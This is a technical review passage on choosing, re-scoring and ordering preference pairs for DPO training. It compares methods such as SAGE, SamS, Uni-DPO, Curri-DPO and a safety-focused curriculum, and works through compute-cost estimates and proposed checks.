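Removing the performance weight lowered the win rate by 1.7 points in one comparison and 3.0 in the other. The smaller drop is close to the sampling error of a single win rate, and the larger one is only suggestive without more seeds. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. The base model's Arena-Hard score fell from 23.9% to 21.4%, but its SedarEval score rose from 38.5 to 40.5 out of 100 (rescaled from grades of 0 to 5). For the base model, length correction had a far larger effect than any weight.

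### Is refreshing the reason these methods work?

To isolate the effect of re-scoring pairs, researchers would compare two sets of runs with the same scoring method and training budget. They would fix the selection after a short warm-up in one set and recompute the scores during training in the other.

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues run this test on their own methods, SAGE and SamS. The Uni-DPO ablation removes the performance weight rather than freezing each pair's weight at an early value. A frozen weight would still distinguish between pairs but wouldn't adjust as the policy changes.

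Among SAGE's baselines, dynamic loss selection scored 36.34 and static gradient ranking scored 35.69, a gap of only 0.65 points. One AIME24 problem accounts for 0.4 points of that gap, and the full gap is smaller than the typical difference between two single runs. The two methods also rank pairs by different quantities.

Wu and colleagues also varied the refresh interval. Refreshing every 25 steps gave the best final result, and shorter and longer intervals did slightly worse. They interpret this as a balance between outdated scores and unnecessary computation. But unnecessary computation doesn't explain lower accuracy, so the small decline at short intervals may be noise.

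SAGE scores each pair once per pass, so a longer interval mainly means that some scores are older when they are used. The small differences in results between intervals suggest that scores remain usable over the range tested, but they don't show what would happen with scores from hundreds of steps earlier. A simple way to test this would be to score every pool at step 25, then train on the pools in the usual order without re-scoring them.

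SamS also has a useful comparison with a one-time filter, Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO, which keeps the easiest half of the pairs.

| Method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% |
| Selective DPO | 41.7% | 40.9% |
| DPO with SamS | 42.2% | 40.5% |
| Selective DPO with SamS | 46.5% | 44.0% |

Selective DPO's one-time filter and SamS were nearly tied. Using both worked better, with Selective DPO first removing the harder pairs and SamS then keeping 75% of each batch. This improvement suggests that the methods remove different kinds of unhelpful pairs. It doesn't show that SamS needs up-to-date scores, because SamS's reward also uses different criteria from Selective DPO's validation loss. Applying a frozen copy of the SamS scores to the same easy pairs would test whether updating them matters.

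Jin and colleagues compared selecting pairs once with selecting them after every epoch and found no clear advantage to repeating the selection, but they also generated new responses each time. Overall, the evidence for choosing pairs carefully is better than the evidence for doing so repeatedly.

### What re-scoring costs

Training on a pair requires a forward pass and then a backward pass, which computes the gradient. By a common rule of thumb, the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, so training on a pair takes three times as much as the forward pass alone.

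Scoring a pair takes 1 unit of computation, and training on it takes 3. Scoring a whole pool and then training on a share γ of it therefore takes 1 + 3γ units per pair in the pool, compared with 3 for training on the whole pool. Re-scoring saves computation when γ is below two thirds.

If the method can reuse the forward pass from scoring, the kept pairs need only a backward pass, and the total falls to 1 + 2γ, which is lower than 3 whenever the method drops any pairs.

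| Share kept γ | Separate scoring: 1 + 3γ | Reused forward pass: 1 + 2γ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 1.8 |

SAGE can't reuse the forward pass, because the policy changes while it works through the pool. If the share of pairs it keeps falls linearly from 100% to 40%, the average is 70%, and the run takes slightly more compute than training on everything. Wu and colleagues report similar wall-clock times, which fits this estimate. Starting with a lower share would save compute, but early scores are the least informative.

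SamS can reuse the forward pass because it selects pairs within the current batch. Keeping half the pairs should save about a third of the policy's computation, but a run took 2.4 hours with SamS and 2.3 hours with ordinary DPO. Training the scheduler, which draws on 32 stored batches in every round, probably offset most of the saving. Peak memory per GPU did fall by about 18%.

Uni-DPO needs no extra pass, since it computes its weights from log-probabilities that the loss already requires. Peng and colleagues measured that its total operations differed from DPO's by less than 0.001%. It doesn't save any work either, because every pair still gets a backward pass and someone has to supply the quality scores.

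These estimates leave out the reference model. Its forward pass adds 1 unit per pair unless the developer has stored its log-probabilities, which don't change unless the reference model does. If a method computes these log-probabilities during scoring and reuses them for training, separate scoring takes 2 + 3γ units, compared with 4 for ordinary training, so it saves compute only if γ is below two thirds, as before. If the method recomputes them for the kept pairs, γ must be below one half.

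A rule that uses each pair's gradient, such as Dynamic Trajectory Valuation, requires at least some backward computation even for pairs it skips, so it will save less.

Re-scoring should also be compared with a one-time filter. Over three epochs at γ = 50%, training on all pairs takes 9 units of computation per pair in the dataset. Scoring once takes 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 units, plus any warm-up, while scoring before every epoch takes 3 × 2.5 = 7.5. The extra scoring must improve the model enough to justify about a third more computation than the one-time filter.

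### A check with two checkpoints

To test whether re-scoring pairs later in training would change the selection by more than chance, a developer can train the model twice, changing only the random seed, and set aside a sample of pairs that neither run trains on. The developer scores the sample in both runs at an early checkpoint, when a one-time filter would make its selection, and again at a later one. At each checkpoint, the filter keeps the same share of pairs as it would in real use.

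Suppose the sample has 1,000 pairs and the filter keeps 500. Two random selections of 500 would share about 250 pairs. The table gives the number of shared pairs for two invented datasets.

| Selections compared | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Early: run 1 and run 2 | 430 | 340 |
| Late: run 1 and run 2 | 440 | 440 |
| Early in run 1, late in run 2 | 340 | 370 |

In dataset A, the selections from two runs with different seeds largely overlap at each checkpoint, sharing at least 430 pairs, but the early and late selections share only 340. Sampling error is about 10 pairs, so the selection has changed by more than seed variation can explain, and refreshing the selection during training is worth trying.

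In dataset B, the early selection shares a similar number of pairs with the late one (370), but here the early ranking is unreliable. Selections from two runs at the early checkpoint share even fewer pairs. With this much noise, the early-to-late overlap would be about 375 even if the underlying order never changed, assuming the scores follow bell curves. The developer could average the early scores from several runs, or wait until the later checkpoint and filter once.

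The early-to-late comparison should use different runs, because selections from the same run reflect the same data order and can look more alike than they would across seeds. The developer can also compare run 2's early selection with run 1's late one and average the results. With only two runs, a gap of 10 or 20 pairs isn't enough to justify refreshing.

Scoring the sample four times takes 4,000 forward passes, which is little compute compared with the second training run. For a large model, a developer could first try the check on a smaller model from the same family, although the smaller model's rankings may change at a different speed. If the check shows a real change, the next step is to compare final models trained with and without refreshing.

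## Ordering pairs from easy to hard when difficulty changes

A curriculum sets when the policy trains on each pair. It usually starts with easy pairs and moves on to harder ones, in the hope that the policy learns broad preferences first and finer distinctions later. For this to work, the pairs must be ranked by difficulty, and the ranking must stay roughly right until training reaches the hard ones. Otherwise, a pair saved for the end may already be saturated by the time the policy trains on it.

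### Easy for a judge, hard for the policy

One way to measure a pair's difficulty is to have a judge outside the policy score both responses. The pair counts as easy if the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one. Another way is to use the policy's own margin, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a sign of "model-perceived difficulty". A low margin means the policy hasn't yet learned the preference.

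The two can disagree. Suppose one prompt asks the model to convert a recipe from cups to grams. The chosen response gets every amount right, and the rejected one has the same layout but several wrong amounts. Another prompt asks for a condolence message, and both responses are kind, but one is slightly warmer. The table gives invented judge scores and mid-training margins for both pairs.

| Pair | Judge's scores | Difficulty for the judge | Margin | Gradient weight | Difficulty for the policy |
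|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 9 and 3 | Easy | −0.4 | 0.60 | Hard |
| Condolence | 8 and 7 | Hard | 1.5 | 0.18 | Easy |

The policy has learned to write warmly from many other pairs, so it already favours the better condolence message without having trained on that pair, but it hasn't learned to convert units. A curriculum based on the judge's scores would save the condolence pair for last, when the policy may have almost nothing left to learn from it.

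On real data the two measures can be almost unrelated, as Peng and colleagues found in their tests of Uni-DPO.

### Curri-DPO and its three stages

Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) proposed Curri-DPO, an early curriculum method for DPO, in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*. For each prompt, a judge ranks four responses from best to worst. The method pairs the best response with the worst to make an easy pair, with the third-best to make a medium pair, and with the second-best to make a hard pair. The policy trains on all the easy pairs, then the medium ones, then the hard ones. After each stage, the current policy becomes the new reference model.

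Pattnaik and colleagues report that Zephyr-7B trained with Curri-DPO scores 7.43 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and has win rates up to 7.5% higher than with standard DPO. Some of that gain could come from replacing the reference model, and some from the extra pairs, since Curri-DPO uses three per prompt and standard DPO uses one.

The order is also only approximate across prompts. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* that the labels "easy" and "hard" are comparable only within one prompt. If four answers to a tax question score 6, 5, 4 and 3, the easy pair has a gap of 3. If four jokes score 9, 8, 5 and 1, even the medium pair has a gap of 4, yet it comes a stage later.

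Zhang and colleagues later used two versions of Curri-DPO as baselines for their own selection rule, one ordering the pairs by GPT-4 scores and the other by reward-model scores. The table gives each trained model's win rate against the same model before preference training.

| Model | Test | All pairs, unordered | Curri-DPO, GPT-4 scores | Curri-DPO, reward-model scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | 77.6% | 74.2% | 74.6% |
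| Llama-3.1-8B | AlpacaEval | 78.4% | 75.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Vicuna-Bench | 73.8% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arena-Hard | 81.4% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | UltraFeedback | 61.4% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval | 63.9% | 62.4% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Vicuna-Bench | 62.1% | 54.7% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard | 59.6% | 62.5% | 64.0% |

Curri-DPO did worse than unordered training in 12 of the 16 comparisons, though often by only a point or two. These results come from a competitor's implementation, and competitors have less reason to tune a baseline carefully. The dataset has only one pair per prompt, so if Zhang and colleagues ordered those existing pairs, they tested sorting by quality gap but not the original design, which uses three pairs per prompt.

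This order might hurt training because Curri-DPO puts pairs with a small gap in scores last. A judge is most likely to label these pairs the wrong way round, and few updates remain to correct what the model learns from the wrong labels.

### A fixed order based on the starting model

Kumar and colleagues measure difficulty with the model they are about to train. The model answers each prompt, and a small separate network turns that answer and the pair's two responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The score is the cosine similarity between the model's answer and the chosen response, minus its similarity to the rejected one. A pair with a high score counts as easy because the model's answer is already much closer to the chosen response than to the rejected one. Unlike the DPO margin, this score differs between pairs before the first update. It also puts pairs from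 different prompts on the same scale.

They took three models whose safety training other developers had removed and trained them to refuse harmful requests. They tested their own method, Staged-Competence, which combines three ideas, against simpler versions of it. The table shows how often the trained models still gave harmful responses, averaged over three benchmarks and three seeds.

| Method | Order of the pairs | Reference model | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
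|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | Fixed | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | Fixed | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Curri-DPO | Three stages, shuffled within each | Replaced after each stage | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| Sqrt-Competence | Random draws from a growing pool | Fixed | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% |
| Staged-Competence | Three stages, with a growing pool in each | Replaced after each stage | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

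Every curriculum beat random order on every model. The Sequential curriculum is the cleanest test of order because it changes nothing else. Its gains on Llama and Yi are much larger than the variation between seeds. Its gain on Qwen is less certain because standard DPO's scores on one of the three benchmarks had a standard deviation of 10 points.

The much larger gain for Qwen with Sqrt-Competence may have little to do with order. At each step, this method draws pairs at random from those below a difficulty limit, and the limit rises with the square root of training time. Let d be a pair's rank, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. If the limit starts near zero, the pair enters the pool after a fraction d² of the run, and the policy trains on it about

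2(1 − d)

times as often as on the average pair. Over five epochs, the policy sees the easiest pairs about ten times, a pair three quarters of the way up the ranking two or three times, and the very hardest almost never. So the method is also a soft filter against hard pairs, and in Gao and colleagues' tests, dropping hard pairs helped more than sorting the rest.

Staged-Competence repeats this within each stage, so the hardest pairs in every stage also get little training. The average gap in log-probability between safe and unsafe responses jumped at each stage boundary, which Kumar and colleagues take as proof that each new group of pairs provides a new training signal. But replacing the reference model also resets every gradient weight to one half, which could cause a jump even if the stages contained random pairs. Training in stages with pairs assigned at random would distinguish the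 two explanations.

The benefit also varied across tests. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, Staged-Competence ranked the chosen response above the rejected one only 1 to 3 points more often than standard DPO, while the rate of harmful responses on the outside benchmarks fell by 8 to 25 points. A curriculum may therefore improve accuracy on held-out pairs only slightly and still change how the model behaves elsewhere.

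These results depend on careful cleaning. Kumar and colleagues found that 82% of the chosen responses in one of their two source datasets were unsafe, and that 87% of the rejected responses in the other were safe. They kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. Without that step, many reversed pairs would probably have looked hard and ended up in the final stage.

Kumar and colleagues use the model itself to order the pairs, but they compute the order only once. Before training, the Llama model gave harmful responses to more than 90% of the benchmark requests, and standard DPO cut that to 22%. A model that has changed this much would also answer the training prompts differently, so many pairs would get different scores. The method still worked, which suggests that an old order can be useful, but they did not compare it with a version that used updated scores.

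### SAGE's shifting mixture

In SAGE, Wu and colleagues sort pairs into three broad groups, rather than ranking them individually, and change the mixture as training proceeds. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge how obvious the error in each rejected solution was and to rate the quality of its reasoning from 1 to 5. Easy pairs have an obvious error and a quality rating of 1 or 2, and medium pairs have a less obvious error and a rating of 2 or 3. All other pairs count as hard. Labelling the whole dataset cost about $3.

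This gives 2,674 easy pairs, 1,046 medium ones and 414 hard ones. The label "hard" is a little misleading, because the judge considered the error obvious in about 350 of the hard pairs. Those pairs are in the group only because the rejected solution was otherwise fairly well reasoned.

SAGE scores pairs in groups called pools, and the mixture changes linearly from one pool to the next. The table shows the resulting mixture for a pool of 400 pairs.

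| Point in the schedule | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 360 (90%) | 40 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
| Middle | 260 (65%) | 100 (25%) | 40 (10%) |
| End | 160 (40%) | 160 (40%) | 80 (20%) |

The average mixture is 65% easy, 25% medium and 10% hard, which is almost exactly the make-up of the dataset. The two must match because the pools don't overlap and together contain every pair. If the schedule ended at 30% hard pairs instead of 20%, it would need about 620 of them, but there are only 414. The schedule therefore changes the order of the pairs without discarding any.

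SAGE's selection step skips more pairs late in training, when the hard ones arrive. Even if the selection ignored difficulty, the policy would train on about 74% of the easy pairs, 64% of the medium ones and 60% of the hard ones in each pass. Combining an easy-to-hard order with an increasingly strict filter therefore makes hard pairs less likely to be used, regardless of their current value.

When Wu and colleagues removed the pool construction, accuracy fell on all four tests, but by amounts that could be due to chance. The drops total about 15 problems out of 2,486. The ablation therefore provides little evidence that this curriculum helps, though an effect of half a percentage point could easily go undetected.

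### Recomputing difficulty during training

The easiest pairs by current margin are those the policy has already learned. If a curriculum updated an outdated order by rescoring and re-sorting the pairs at every interval, and always began with the easiest, it would keep returning to pairs from which the policy learns almost nothing.

A curriculum that recomputes difficulty therefore needs separate measures of whether a pair suits the current stage of training and whether the policy still has something to learn from it. SAGE roughly follows this approach. Its early pools contain mostly pairs that the judge found easy, and within each pool it generally favours pairs with low margins. In the earlier example, SAGE would be likely to pick the recipe pair near the start and skip the condolence pair later on.

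In this design, the margins stay up to date, but the judge's groups never change. SAGE's gain over training on all the pairs also combines the effects of the order, the selection and the smaller amount of training. SamS re-estimates the value of pairs for every batch, but it doesn't order them from easy to hard. *Teaching According to Talents!* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adjusts difficulty to the model's current ability, but for instruction tuning, where each example has one target answer and no rejected response.

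Sun and colleagues' alignment-stage hypothesis also implies that different pairs help at different times, but it is about the diversity and quality of the responses, not how hard they are to tell apart.

### A curriculum that allows for drift

A curator can use outside labels for the broad order and the current policy for fine adjustments. Three difficulty groups are probably enough, because a judge can usually tell an obvious error from a subtle one, but the exact order of two similar pairs is unreliable and may change during training. Every pool should mix the groups, as SAGE's pools do, so that a pair in the wrong group isn't held back until the end.

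The evidence for ordering by outside labels is mixed. Pattnaik and colleagues found gains, Zhang and colleagues found mostly losses, and SAGE's ablation was too small to be conclusive. Kumar and colleagues have the most convincing results for a fixed order, but their order came from the starting model and they tested it only on safety. A fair test would compare easy-first, hard-first and shuffled training, using each pair equally often and keeping the reference model fixed. If hard-first did as well as easy-first, gradually increasing difficulty could not explain the benefit.

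Selecting pairs by their current margin has better support than using pools, because removing SAGE's selection step lowered accuracy more than removing its pools did. No one has tested whether the margins need to be current.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trains on the last group with a supervised loss instead of dropping it. The paper measures difficulty by the dataset's ratings, so these are pairs whose two responses have similar ratings. The supervised loss teaches the policy to imitate one response without training it to avoid the other. This makes sense when the responses score 8 and 7, because comparing them teaches little but either is a good example to imitate. A wrong label also does less harm, because the policy then imitates the 7 instead of learning to avoid the 8. The method makes less sense for mathematics pairs, where a reversed label would mean imitating a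 wrong answer.

Skipped pairs should be able to return to training, since a large margin can shrink again when the policy trains on other pairs. SAGE can't bring them back within a pass because each pair belongs to only one pool. Near the end it skips 240 of every 400 pairs, so putting all of them into the next pool would quickly create a backlog. Adding a random 80 of them to each pool would increase the scoring work by only a fifth and show whether many skipped pairs had become useful again. Dynamic Trajectory Valuation, the method of Jia and colleagues, leaves skipped pairs available for later steps, but no experiment has measured how much reusing them helps.
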